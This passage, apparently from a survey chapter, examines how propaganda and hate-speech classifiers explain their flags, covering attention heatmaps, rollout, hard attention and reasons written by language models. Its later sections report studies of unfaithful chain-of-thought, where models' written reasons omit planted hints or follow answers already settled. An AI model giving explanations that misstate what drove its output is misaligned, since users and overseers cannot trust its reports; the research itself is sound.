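The first line transforms the hidden state and squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The second scores the result by comparing it with a vector c, which is the same for every text. Yang and colleagues liken c to a fixed question, "what is the informative word". The third line applies the softmax function, which makes the scores positive and divides them by their total, so the weights α add up to 1. The summary s is the weighted sum of the hidden states, and the last layer classifies it. Training adjusts W, b and c together with the rest of the network.

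The same steps work for sentences. If an article has three sentences with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two thirds of the summary comes from the first sentence. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

The weights therefore rank sentences within one article and cannot compare articles. The weights in a harmless weather report also add up to 1, and one of its sentences will rank highest. The weights can also be nearly equal, in which case the display doesn't single out any sentence. Freeman and colleagues measured how often this happened in 1,268 conversations that the chatbot had handed over. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of items that effectively share the weight. For the three sentences above, it is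 2.3 out of a possible 3. In 20% of the conversations, perplexity was within 0.5 of the maximum. That cutoff also counts weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 as equal, which Freeman and colleagues thought wrong. They later used a cutoff of 0.18, so the share of useless displays is probably below 20%.

A large weight says how much of a sentence went into the summary, but not what it did there. With two labels, the last layer is a logistic regression on the summary, with z = d + w·s. Since s is a weighted sum, z splits into one part per sentence:

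z = d + Σₜ αₜ (w·hₜ)

Suppose d is 0 and the three sentences have the following invented values.

| Sentence | Score | Weight α | w·h | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | −1.0 | −0.09 |

The total of 0.98 gives a probability of 0.73, so the classifier flags the article. A heatmap of the weights would colour the first sentence most strongly, although the second contributed more than twice as much to the flag. The third sentence counted against the flag, which its weight doesn't show. Displaying the contributions would be just as easy, but systems usually display the weights. Even the contributions refer to sentences in context because, as Tutek and Šnajder point out, each hidden state already contains information from the whole text.

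### Which sentence in the article

Yang and colleagues' hierarchical attention network uses attention twice. It combines word vectors into a vector for each sentence, then runs a second recurrent layer over the sentence vectors and combines the outputs into a vector for the document. Every prediction therefore comes with weights for the words in each sentence and for the sentences in the document.

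A hierarchical attention network can point to sentences in an article after training with only one label per article, without marked spans like those in the PTC corpus. This is perhaps the best practical argument for attention in this field. However, the weights explain the classification of the whole article, so the network would not necessarily flag a sentence with a weight of 0.67 if it saw that sentence alone.

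Yang and colleagues tested the network on reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon and on questions from Yahoo Answers. One Yelp review praises the pork belly as delicious, then says the writer doesn't even like scallops "and these were a-m-a-z-i-n-g". The network correctly predicted five stars and put little weight on the remark about not liking scallops, which would be a complaint out of context. The weight of the word "good" also depended on the review, which isn't possible with a fixed list of positive words. It was mostly low in one-star reviews, where "good" often follows "not" or concerns a side issue, and rose with the rating.

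The attention weights improved accuracy a little, so they do affect the predictions. On the 2013 Yelp data, the network got 68.2% of ratings right, compared with 67.0% for a version that averaged the words and sentences. Across all six datasets, the gain was between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points.

In their heatmaps, Yang and colleagues multiplied each word's weight by the square root of its sentence's weight, so that important words in unimportant sentences would stay visible. If two words each have a weight of 0.5, one in the first sentence of the three-sentence example and one in the third, multiplying by the sentence weights themselves gives 0.33 and 0.045, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Using the square roots gives 0.41 and 0.15, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. This is a sensible choice for a reader, but the colours understate how unevenly the network weighted the sentences.

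Singhania, Fernandez and Rao (2023), in *3HAN*, adapted the design to fake news by adding a third level of attention for the headline. They contrast it with networks without attention, which "work like a black box", and suggest that human fact-checkers start with the sentences that have the highest weights. In their sample article, the top sentence was the false claim "Even refugee welcoming Canada levies a 12 percent penalty on immigrant money". Its weight was 0.287, about six times an equal share among 21 sentences.

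This is a striking example, but it is only one article, and the network's input gave it no way to check what Canada charges immigrants. The training articles were labelled by website, with every article from 19 sites counted as fake and every article from 9 others as genuine. Simple classifiers that only counted words got 90% to 92% right on this data, and 3HAN got 96.8%. As with the PTC corpus, a network could do well by learning the habits of particular sites, and its weights would then highlight phrases typical of those sites, whether or not they were true.

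*dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019) extended attention to readers' comments on social media. Its network scores how well each sentence of an article matches each comment and uses the scores to weight both. One article claimed that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians. In the comment with the highest weight, a reader objected that a president has no power to grant citizenship. Unlike a highlighted word, a highlighted comment like this can state a reason.

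Shu and colleagues compared their sentence weights with scores from ClaimBuster, a program that rates how much a sentence needs fact-checking. Ranking sentences by these weights matched ClaimBuster's ranking better than a hierarchical attention network did, and both did better than a random order. To check the comment weights, they showed three crowd workers the top five comments from their network and from an earlier attention network for each of 50 fake articles. The workers preferred the list from Shu and colleagues' network in 98 of 150 choices. Both checks measure how plausible the explanations are, not how faithfully they reflect the way the network reached its classification.

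### Choosing among BERT's weights

The recurrent classifier has one attention step between the words and its output, so it is obvious which weights to show. The standard version of BERT uses attention in all 12 of its layers, and each layer has 12 heads that calculate separate weights. In every head, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a weight for every token in the sentence. A 20-token sentence therefore has 57,600 weights, while a heatmap of the sentence shows only 20, one per token.

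*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes how BERT adds a special classification token in front of the text and how the classification layer uses only that token's final vector. A natural way to explain a prediction is therefore to show the attention weight from this token to each word. The simplest method averages these weights over the heads in the last layer.

The difficulty is that the layers below have already mixed the words. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "Washington" may hold mostly information from "stupid". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original words. Each layer of BERT adds its output to its input, so if V holds the vectors and W the layer's weights averaged over heads, the layer computes roughly V + WV = (W + I)V. Here I is the identity matrix, which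 stands for each token keeping its own vector. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout multiplies these matrices together, from the last layer to the first. The table gives an invented example, a network with two layers and a text of two words. Each row shows where one token gets its new vector from.

| Layer and token | From classification token | From "Washington" | From "stupid" |
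|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Layer 1, "Washington" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, "stupid" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

After the halving step, the classification token's row in layer 2 becomes 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The share that comes from the original word "stupid" is then

0.60 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.45

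where 0.35, 0.40 and 0.95 are the adjusted "stupid" entries of the three rows in layer 1. Suppose also that layer 2 has two heads, which give "Washington" weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A designer could then choose any of these displays for the same prediction:

| Weights shown for the classification token | "Washington" | "stupid" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head A | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Layer 2, head B | 0.10 | 0.60 |
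| Layer 2, average of heads | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Layer 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Rollout | 0.19 | 0.45 |

Two of the five displays tell the editor that the flag is about Washington, and three that it is about an insult.

Real networks show similar differences. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets", where the answer depends on "key". In the examples they plot, the classification token's weights above the third layer were almost equal for all words, so a heatmap of the last layer would look blank. They also replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. The last layer's raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with that ranking, and rollout had 0.71. In the first layer the order was reversed, with 0.69 for the raw weights and 0.32 for rollout.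 On a smaller relative of BERT that classified the sentiment of film reviews, neither the raw weights nor rollout had a correlation above 0.13 with another importance measure. Rollout's advantage on the verb task may therefore be weak evidence about how well it explains a propaganda classifier.

The halves in rollout's formula are an assumption, since a layer can change some tokens much more than others. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that words like "influence" refer here to what the multiplied weights encode, not to how the hidden states really change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to photographs, describes it as a closer readout of a transformer's computation than gradient-based methods. But rollout does not depend on the predicted class, so it gives the same heatmap whichever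 label is being explained, which is Rudin's complaint about the husky and the flute.

Attention weights can also be adjusted for vector length. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) uses a finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that very common words often get large weights but have short vectors, so they add little to the result. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector corrects for this and would fade a word like "the" in a heatmap.

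Mihaila trains a small network on human highlights to learn which combinations of attention weights mark an important word. For each token, the network takes 24 numbers, the weights from and to the classification token in each of the last layer's 12 heads. After training on sentiment and grammar examples, it matched human highlights in hate speech with an F1 of 47.3, against 39.6 for the best of 13 other methods. Mihaila considers agreement with people the better standard for high-stakes uses. But this trains the network to give plausible explanations, so it might highlight the insults in a sentence that BERT had flagged because of "Washington".

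*Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection with Fine-Tuned BERT* (Yoosuf and Yang, 2019) describes the system that won a competition to find and name propaganda techniques in the PTC corpus. Yoosuf and Yang write that one benefit of a transformer is "a more explainable model". To choose which attention heads to examine, they computed how strongly the training error responds when a head is turned down. Some heads gave high weights to adjectives and adverbs, which could help detect several techniques. In others, every word in the sentence gave a high weight to certain "loaded" words.

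Those patterns fit what a reader would hope to find, but Yoosuf and Yang say the roles of the heads are not clear cut. Selection is also a problem, because with 144 heads available, some will probably match any given idea of propaganda. Most of the heads with high importance scores were in layers 5 to 8, while the maps in the paper come from layers 9 and 11. The system's F1 on the test articles was 24.9, and it scored zero on nine of the 18 techniques, including straw man, so there were no successful detections of those nine to explain.

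In *A Novel Perspective to Look At Attention*, Liu, Greene and Dong (2022) avoid having to choose a layer by designing a simpler network, with one layer of up to 180 heads and a second attention step that weights the heads. They then find which words each head gives the most weight across a whole news collection and treat the head as a topic, such as one they labelled "Partisan". A head treated this way is close to a named feature, except that it is named after training and only some heads are worth naming. Their best version sorted news into 15 categories with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.1% for BERT. But the topic coherence scores they report come from a version with simpler word vectors, which reached 79.8%.

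### Hard attention

All the weights so far are soft, so a word with a weight of 0.01 still enters the summary. Hard attention gives each word a 1 or a 0, and the network predicts from only the words with a 1. The display then needs no cutoff or colour scale.

Without a further constraint, a network that selects which words a classifier sees has a reason to keep too few. If a comment contains two insults and one is enough for a correct prediction, training favours dropping the other. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) wanted complete highlights of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. A moderator needs to see every attack to make a fair decision, and a user who sees only one insult highlighted may conclude that the rest of the post was acceptable. In their validation data, 29% of the attacking comments contained more than one attack.

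Their model has three parts, all recurrent networks. A generator goes through the comment and marks each word 1 or 0. A predictor estimates from the marked words how strongly the comment attacks someone. An adversary makes the same estimate from the words that the generator left out. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

cost = [f(kept) − y]² + λ₁ · (words kept) + λ₁λ₂ · (switches) + λ₃ · [f₂(left out) − f₂(nothing)]²

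Here y is the true label, f is the predictor and f₂ the adversary. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second rewards short highlights. A switch is a point where the marks change from 0 to 1 or back, so the third term favours whole phrases over scattered words. Carton and colleagues added the last term, which is large when the adversary can still find a personal attack in the unmarked words.

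The example below uses their settings (λ₁ = 0.0015, λ₂ = 2, λ₃ = 1) and a comment that has two four-word insults in the middle of other text. The predictions are invented.

| Highlight | Prediction error | Words kept | Switches | Cost without adversary | Adversary term | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insult | 0.0025 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.0145 | (0.80 − 0.05)² = 0.5625 | 0.577 |
| Both insults | 0.0016 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.0256 | (0.08 − 0.05)² = 0.0009 | 0.027 |

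Without the adversary the shorter highlight is cheaper, and with it the complete one wins easily.

The adversary could have detected attacks from the blanks alone, because a blank shows where the generator found one. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues swapped marks between attacking and harmless comments for about half the comments in each training batch. They also set the predictor's output to 0.05 when the generator highlights nothing, because the usual random starting values give about 0.5, which makes no sense for a comment without attacks.

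To check the highlights, 40 students marked the personal attacks in 1,089 comments. A word counted as part of an attack if most of the comment's annotators had marked it. The original hard-attention model had a word-level F1 of 44. Adding the new default output raised it to 49, and adding the adversary as well raised it to 53. LIME, applied to a similar predictor, got 33. Individual students averaged 55 when compared with the majority of the other annotators. The full model caught at least part of 87% of the attacks. Its F1 for classifying comments was 77, against 78 for the same kind of predictor without any highlighting. The generator learned only from labels on whole comments, although Carton and colleagues used part of the marked set to tune the settings.

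Hard attention provides a stronger guarantee than soft weights because words outside the highlight do not reach the predictor. But the generator processes the entire comment before selecting which words to keep. Since an empty highlight leads to a prediction of 0.05, the generator can determine the outcome by highlighting nothing, and the display does not show why it did so.

Carton and colleagues worried that an explanation gives the model one more way to be wrong, that people may find a bad highlight harder to diagnose than a bad label, and that highlights could make moderators too confident in the model. They were also unsure whether copying human highlighting is the best way to help a moderator, and called for extensive tests with users, which they ran in 2020.

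## The case for written reasons from language models

A heatmap can colour "stupid and petty" without telling the reader what is wrong with those words. A list of features can report that the sentence is unusually negative without showing which words make it so. A language model, which is a neural network that generates text one word at a time, can do both in a sentence of prose:

*Loaded language: "stupid" and "petty" express contempt for Washington but don't tell the reader what happened there.*

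Most propaganda research on explanations from 2025 and 2026 uses written reasons from language models. The reader learns which technique was used and where, without having to interpret a colour scale or a sentiment score. Prose can also explain techniques that can't be identified from any particular word. For a straw man, the explanation can include what the opponent really claimed and how the article distorts it, which neither a highlight nor any of Yu and colleagues' 44 numbers can express.

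The drawback is that a written reason may have no connection with the flag. An attention weight or a feature's contribution is at least part of the calculation that led to the flag, whereas a written reason is extra output, and a language model can write a fluent one for almost any label. *PropXplain* (Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who recalls asking people, "Can I get a half billion dollar bond?" One version of a language model labelled the sentence propaganda and gave the reason that it is a personal anecdote, probably meant to persuade. Another version labelled it not propaganda and gave the reason that it is a straightforward statement without manipulative language. A reader who saw only one of these reasons would probably accept it.

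### Reasons written from the correct answer

The second version of that model was trained on about 18,500 Arabic and 4,500 English examples with explanations, all news paragraphs or tweets. Human annotators labelled the texts, and OpenAI's o1 model was then given each text with its correct label and wrote up to 100 words on why the label was right. Hasanain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to output a label followed by an explanation in the same style. Kmainasi and colleagues later extended the whole collection, including the test texts, from about 27,000 to about 48,000 texts. They also added techniques and spans to the annotations, and again had o1 write the explanations from the correct annotations.

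So o1 wrote reasons for labels it had been given, and Llama learned to write similar reasons after each label. Because the label comes first, the words of the explanation cannot have influenced it. Suppose Llama had learned to label any sentence mentioning Washington as propaganda. After flagging the sentence about "stupid and petty" things, it would still write about the insults, because the explanations it learned from discuss rhetoric.

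This matters a great deal to an editor deciding whether to trust the classifier, but it may not matter much for teaching readers about propaganda. Those readers want to know why the sentence deserves the label, and giving o1 the correct label keeps it from justifying a wrong one.

Hasanain and colleagues had people rate o1's explanations on a five-point scale for four qualities, including "faithfulness", which averaged 4.35 for Arabic and 4.72 for English. The raters saw the text, the human annotators' label and the explanation, and the guidelines asked "how well the explanation reflects the logic behind the label". Because people had chosen the labels, there was no classifier whose reasoning the explanations could reflect, and the raters had no record of how the annotators had reasoned. A high score therefore means that the explanation makes a good argument for the label, which Jacovi and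 Goldberg would call plausibility. The raters also scored plausibility separately, and the averages were nearly the same, at 4.42 for Arabic and 4.71 for English.

The ratings support using o1's explanations as training material, as Hasanain and colleagues intended, but they don't cover the explanations that the fine-tuned Llama writes. Hasanain and colleagues evaluated those with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing their word vectors, using o1's explanations as the standard. Kmainasi and colleagues did the same for their own model and added a baseline. Their model scored 0.718 in English, but pairing each of o1's explanations with a random other one gave 0.63, so much of the similarity comes from stock phrasing. Kmainasi and colleagues add that such measures don't assess whether an explanation reflects the model's own decision process, a question they leave to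 future work.

### Reasons from a second model

*Propasafe-Hybrid* (Kimmeth, Roy and Sharma, 2026) divides the work between two models. A BERT classifier fine-tuned on the PTC corpus runs locally and gives every sentence a probability of being propaganda. The interface highlights sentences in yellow from 0.50 and in red above 0.75. The program then sends the highlighted sentences, with definitions of propaganda techniques, to an OpenAI model (GPT-5.2 by default), which returns a technique and a short explanation. In a typical 40-sentence article it sends only five to eight sentences, which keeps the cost down.

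Kimmeth and colleagues write that users can "immediately understand why a sentence was flagged", but the explanation users get is GPT-5.2's own reading of the sentence. GPT-5.2 has no access to BERT's internal workings. If BERT flagged the sentence because of "Washington", GPT-5.2 will still write about "stupid and petty", and the reader will credit BERT with recognising insults. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies even more strongly here, because the second model in Rudin's argument at least imitates the first one's outputs, which GPT-5.2 is not meant to do.

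The two models sometimes disagree, and then BERT's decision stands. If GPT-5.2 finds no technique, the sentence keeps its colour and the technique panel stays blank. The same happens if GPT-5.2 names a technique outside the program's list of 17, because the software silently drops such labels. The program records both cases as "empty", so a user who looks up the record cannot tell whether GPT-5.2 found no technique or named one that isn't on the list.

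Kimmeth and colleagues chose this design so that an ambiguous answer from the second model never removes a highlight. But it leaves some readers with a red sentence and no reason, even when there are grounds to doubt the flag. A line such as "a second model found no known technique here" would make those grounds clear.

### Reasons written before the flag

Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, object that explanations like those in PropXplain play no part in the detection. Their system, ReCoT, puts the reasoning first. For each article and technique, it prompts a language model to work out in written steps, called a chain of thought, whether the article contains the technique, then to state a conclusion, and only then to copy out the spans.

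ReCoT starts with whatever reasoning the model produces for each training article, so it needs no explanations written by people. In each of 25 rounds, the model gets the reasoning for a few other articles as examples and generates a new version, which the program keeps if its spans overlap better with the annotators' spans. Improved reasoning is then more likely to be used as an example for other articles. For a new article, the prompt includes a few examples from the final pool.

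A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, so its reasoning is part of the input when it writes the spans. For this reason, Afroz and colleagues call the explanation "a causal part of the detection". They are right that the reasoning can affect the spans, which is impossible in PropXplain because the explanation comes after the detection. But the article is also part of the input, and the model could take the spans directly from the article, regardless of its reasoning.

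The 25 rounds are inconclusive because they favour reasoning that comes with good spans, whether or not the reasoning led to the spans. Some of the improvement on the training articles may also be luck, since the model's output varies randomly and the best of many attempts will usually beat the first.

Afroz and colleagues had people compare reasoning from before the first round and after the last, 20 examples of each. Among 11 lay readers, the share of "good" ratings for clarity rose from 15% to 67%. Among nine experts, who had also annotated the data, the share for keeping to the intended technique rose from 0% to 83%. None of the criteria measured whether the model used the reasoning, though one covered whether it was consistent with the spans. Consistency is easy to achieve. In *SMARTER* (2025), a paper on toxicity detection, more than 96% of a language model's explanations agreed with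 its labels.

One of ReCoT's own examples gives some cause for doubt. An Indian article criticises a woman who chanted slogans against a citizenship law while others were applauding health workers during the pandemic. The last step in the final version of the straw man reasoning is that a phrase "could be interpreted as a Straw Man if" it attributes an extreme view to her that may not be accurate. No step establishes whether it does, yet the next line concludes that the article contains propaganda. That answer is correct and the extracted span matches the annotators' well, but the written steps do not establish the conclusion.

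### Testing whether models use what they write

A model may have settled on its answer before it starts to reason. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the internal numbers of several language models just before the first word of reasoning and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the final answer from them. On most tasks its AUC was above 0.9. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random case of one answer above a random case of the other, and guessing gives 0.5. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that a readable answer does not show when a model committed to it. A second result from Cox and colleagues partly addresses this concern. Pushing the internal numbers in the direction their classifier had found often flipped the answer, much more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

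Another test is to alter the reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, for instance by replacing a 2 with a 7 or confidently asserting a wrong answer, then deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the written steps determine the answer, the error should carry through to it.

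| Task | Correct answers without tampering | Share of altered chains that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Altering a step affected the answer more when the task was harder for the model. The kind of alteration mattered much less. Changed numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time in a difficult arithmetic task, while wrong statements in words did so 6.5% of the time in school mathematics.

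A low figure in the last column doesn't prove that the original reasoning had no effect on the answer, because a model that checks its work will recover from a planted error. One of the three models Jia and Mu tested had learned from the outputs of a model trained to reason at length, and it followed the planted errors least often. The figures show that on easy tasks the written steps hardly constrain the answer. If the same holds for propaganda, ReCoT's reasoning would have little influence on whether it flags an obvious insult and more on whether it flags a straw man, which is also where readers most need a written reason.

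Tampering could also show which part of the reasoning affects the output. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model given a finished chain of reasoning mainly follows the explicit statement of the answer and gives much less weight to the steps before it. ReCoT's prompt requires such a statement, a last line saying whether propaganda spans exist. Someone could reverse that line, leave the steps as they are, and see whether the spans change. Afroz and colleagues report no such test.

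A model's written reasoning can influence its answer and still leave out what mattered most. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a planted hint at one of the answers. Some hints presented the answer as the user's own view, and others hid it in metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 89.9% of the time for the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and 39.7% for the worst, Seed-1.6-Flash. Young extends earlier work by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

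These percentages are rough, because three methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. Young also found, in a keyword search, that about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of their final replies did. This result matters more for propaganda flags, because readers of a flagged article would normally see the final reply. In a news article, the outlet's name could act as the hint. A model might flag a sentence because the article comes from Freedom Outpost, which supplied more than a quarter of the PTC corpus, and then write only about loaded language.

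Other findings favour written reasons. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied commonsense and analytical questions, which are closer than arithmetic to judging rhetoric. Models that had learned to reason from a stronger model's output relied heavily on their written steps and often changed their initial answer while writing them. Whether ReCoT's argument holds may therefore depend on which language model ReCoT uses.

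Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had DeepSeek-R1 label about 100,000 film reviews, news items and encyclopedia entries and explain each label. Patil compared the explanations with the words that counted most for or against the label in a simple linear classifier. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones than when it was wrong. This shows that the explanations refer to real cues in the text. But the cues came from the linear classifier, and Patil notes that the comparison does not measure how faithful the explanations are to DeepSeek-R1. An explanation made up to fit a wrong label would also tend to quote the words that point the wrong way.

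The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that a model's explanations helped other language models predict its behaviour. About 7% of explanations for the leading models, and about 15% for two small ones, still misled every predictor. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and acting in a way that would kill four women. It chose not to act, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The rule was clear and easy to apply to the next case, but every predictor that relied on it got GPT-5.2's behaviour wrong.

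## Do attention weights show what the classifier relied on?

Attention weights, unlike written reasons, are part of the calculation that produces a flag, but the words with the largest weights may not be the ones that caused it. Three pairs of researchers ran experiments on this in 2019 and disagreed about how much the weights explain.

### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different output. They tested both claims on recurrent networks with one attention step. Some networks judged the sentiment of film reviews, sorted news by topic, found tweets about drug side effects or recognised diagnoses in hospital discharge notes. Others answered questions about a text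 or judged whether one sentence follows from another.

For comparison they used two measures of a word's importance. The gradient is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The other measure deletes the word and records the change in the output. To compare two rankings of the same words they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words:

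τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. At a τ of 0.4, two rankings put 70% of the pairs in the same order.

In the seven classification tasks, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradient, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and deletion. Gradient and deletion generally agreed much better with each other. Jain and Wallace also trained a simpler network that has no recurrent layer and processes each word separately. In that network, τ between attention and gradient rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Attention weights can therefore track importance, but the recurrent layer seems to weaken the link.

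Kendall's τ gives the order of "the" and "of" the same weight as the order of "stupid" and "the", so unimportant words may lower the correlations. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, and that agreement may be strong among the top few words, usually the only ones a reader notices in a heatmap. They respond that the same noise should have lowered the other correlations just as much, but it didn't.

In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights. For one film review containing the phrase "a waste of time", the network put a large weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. When they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, the output typically moved by 0.006. They then used a program to search for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. For this review, the search found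 a set that emphasised "was" and left the output at 0.01.

They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σ βₜ ln(βₜ/mₜ)

Here m is the average of the two sets. The result is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the two sets have no word in common. For many texts, the search reached a value close to 0.69.

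Discharge notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and the search did not find very different weights that preserved the output. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes reveal the diagnosis, so the output drops when those words get less weight.

### Why the weights can be swapped

As the attention formulas showed, a classifier with two labels computes z = d + Σ αₜ(w·hₜ), where hₜ is the hidden state at word t. Suppose two words have the same hidden state h. Their joint part of the summary is

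α₁h + α₂h = (α₁ + α₂)h

If two words have the same vector h, weights of 0.8 and 0.1 contribute 0.9h in total, whichever word gets the larger weight. Only the total matters, so the split doesn't show which word the classifier needed.

Hidden states in a recurrent network are rarely identical, but they can be similar because each one mixes in context, so the hidden state at "Washington" may also signal an insult. The table gives made-up values of w·h for four words, with and then without this mixing, and two very different sets of weights. The constant d is 0.

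| Word | w·h with mixing | w·h without mixing | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stupid" | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| "petty" | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "become" | 1.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Washington" | 2.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

With mixing, weights A give z = 2.12 and a probability of 0.89, and weights B give z = 2.02 and a probability of 0.88. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between A and B is 0.36, more than half the maximum, yet the probability changes by less than the 0.01 that Jain and Wallace allowed. Without mixing, weights A give a probability of 0.90 and weights B give 0.59.

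Tutek and Šnajder looked for this pattern in real networks by passing each word's hidden state separately through the last layer. In one example sentence about a film, nearly every word, including the neutral ones, gave almost the same probability as the whole sentence. On news topics, when the network was right, single words gave the correct label an average probability of 0.89. When nearly every word leads to the same prediction, the choice of which words to weight most has little effect on the result.

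### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently used an easier test. They checked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, not how well each hidden state represents its word. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the last layer. Without the rescaling, the summary would shrink in a way that never occurs in training.

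Serrano and Smith's networks predicted star ratings for film, restaurant and product reviews, and topics for Yahoo questions. Some were hierarchical attention networks like those of Yang and colleagues, and they removed sentence weights from these. Others had a single attention step over all the words.

Serrano and Smith first compared the effect of removing the largest attention weight with the effect of removing a random one. The largest weight nearly always had the larger effect, and in the exceptions the two weights tended to be close in size. But a weight could be 0.4 larger than another and still make almost no difference to the output. Removing the largest weight did not change the predicted label in the vast majority of texts, even in the hierarchical networks, which usually weighed ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith point out that this is partly because several sentences of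 a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

Next they removed weights one after another until the label changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking at random, by gradient, and by weight times gradient. The gradient is how strongly the probability of the predicted label responds to a small change in one weight. When a classifier with two labels flags a text, the gradient is w·hₜ times a positive factor that is the same for every word, so multiplying it by the weight ranks the words by αₜ(w·hₜ), their contributions to z.

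Removing words in order of attention weight often changed the label sooner than removing them in random order, but ordering them by gradient worked better. In every network with a layer that mixes context, the gradient order was faster than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In the networks that weighed all the words at once, often hundreds of them, Serrano and Smith frequently had to remove a large share before the label changed. An explanation that needs hundreds of words is of little use to a reader, even if it is correct.

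The results improved as the mixing decreased. Labels changed much sooner in networks where each hidden state covers only a few neighbouring words, and sooner still in networks with no mixing at all. In the networks with no mixing, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. However, these networks were less accurate, and with a single attention step they scored 3.2 to 6.4 points below the recurrent versions on the four datasets.

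### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. The search chose new weights separately for each text, and no network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that because training adjusts the attention component together with the rest of the network, weights that the component did not produce are not an equally good explanation. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the component might be unlikely to produce such weights.

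Wiegreffe and Pinter were also not surprised that alternative weightings exist. With two labels, the network reduces an average film review of 179 words to one number, and many weightings of 179 values give the same total. They hold that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation does not make the first one false. This argument is persuasive if one heatmap highlights "stupid" and the other "petty", since either word could justify the flag, but much less persuasive if the other highlights "was", which is not a fair reason to flag a sentence.

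Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four checks for networks with attention. The first sets all the attention weights equal and retrains the network. If the retrained network does just as well, attention contributes nothing, so its weights can't explain the output. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.902 to 0.879 for film reviews, from 0.831 to 0.822 for single sentences from film reviews, and from 0.964 to 0.960 for business versus world news. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news tasks from the later checks and kept the film sentences as a borderline case.

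The second check measures how much the weights vary by chance when the same network is trained eight times from different random starting values. The weights barely changed for film sentences but changed a lot for notes on patients without diabetes. It is therefore less surprising that the search found very different weights for these notes.

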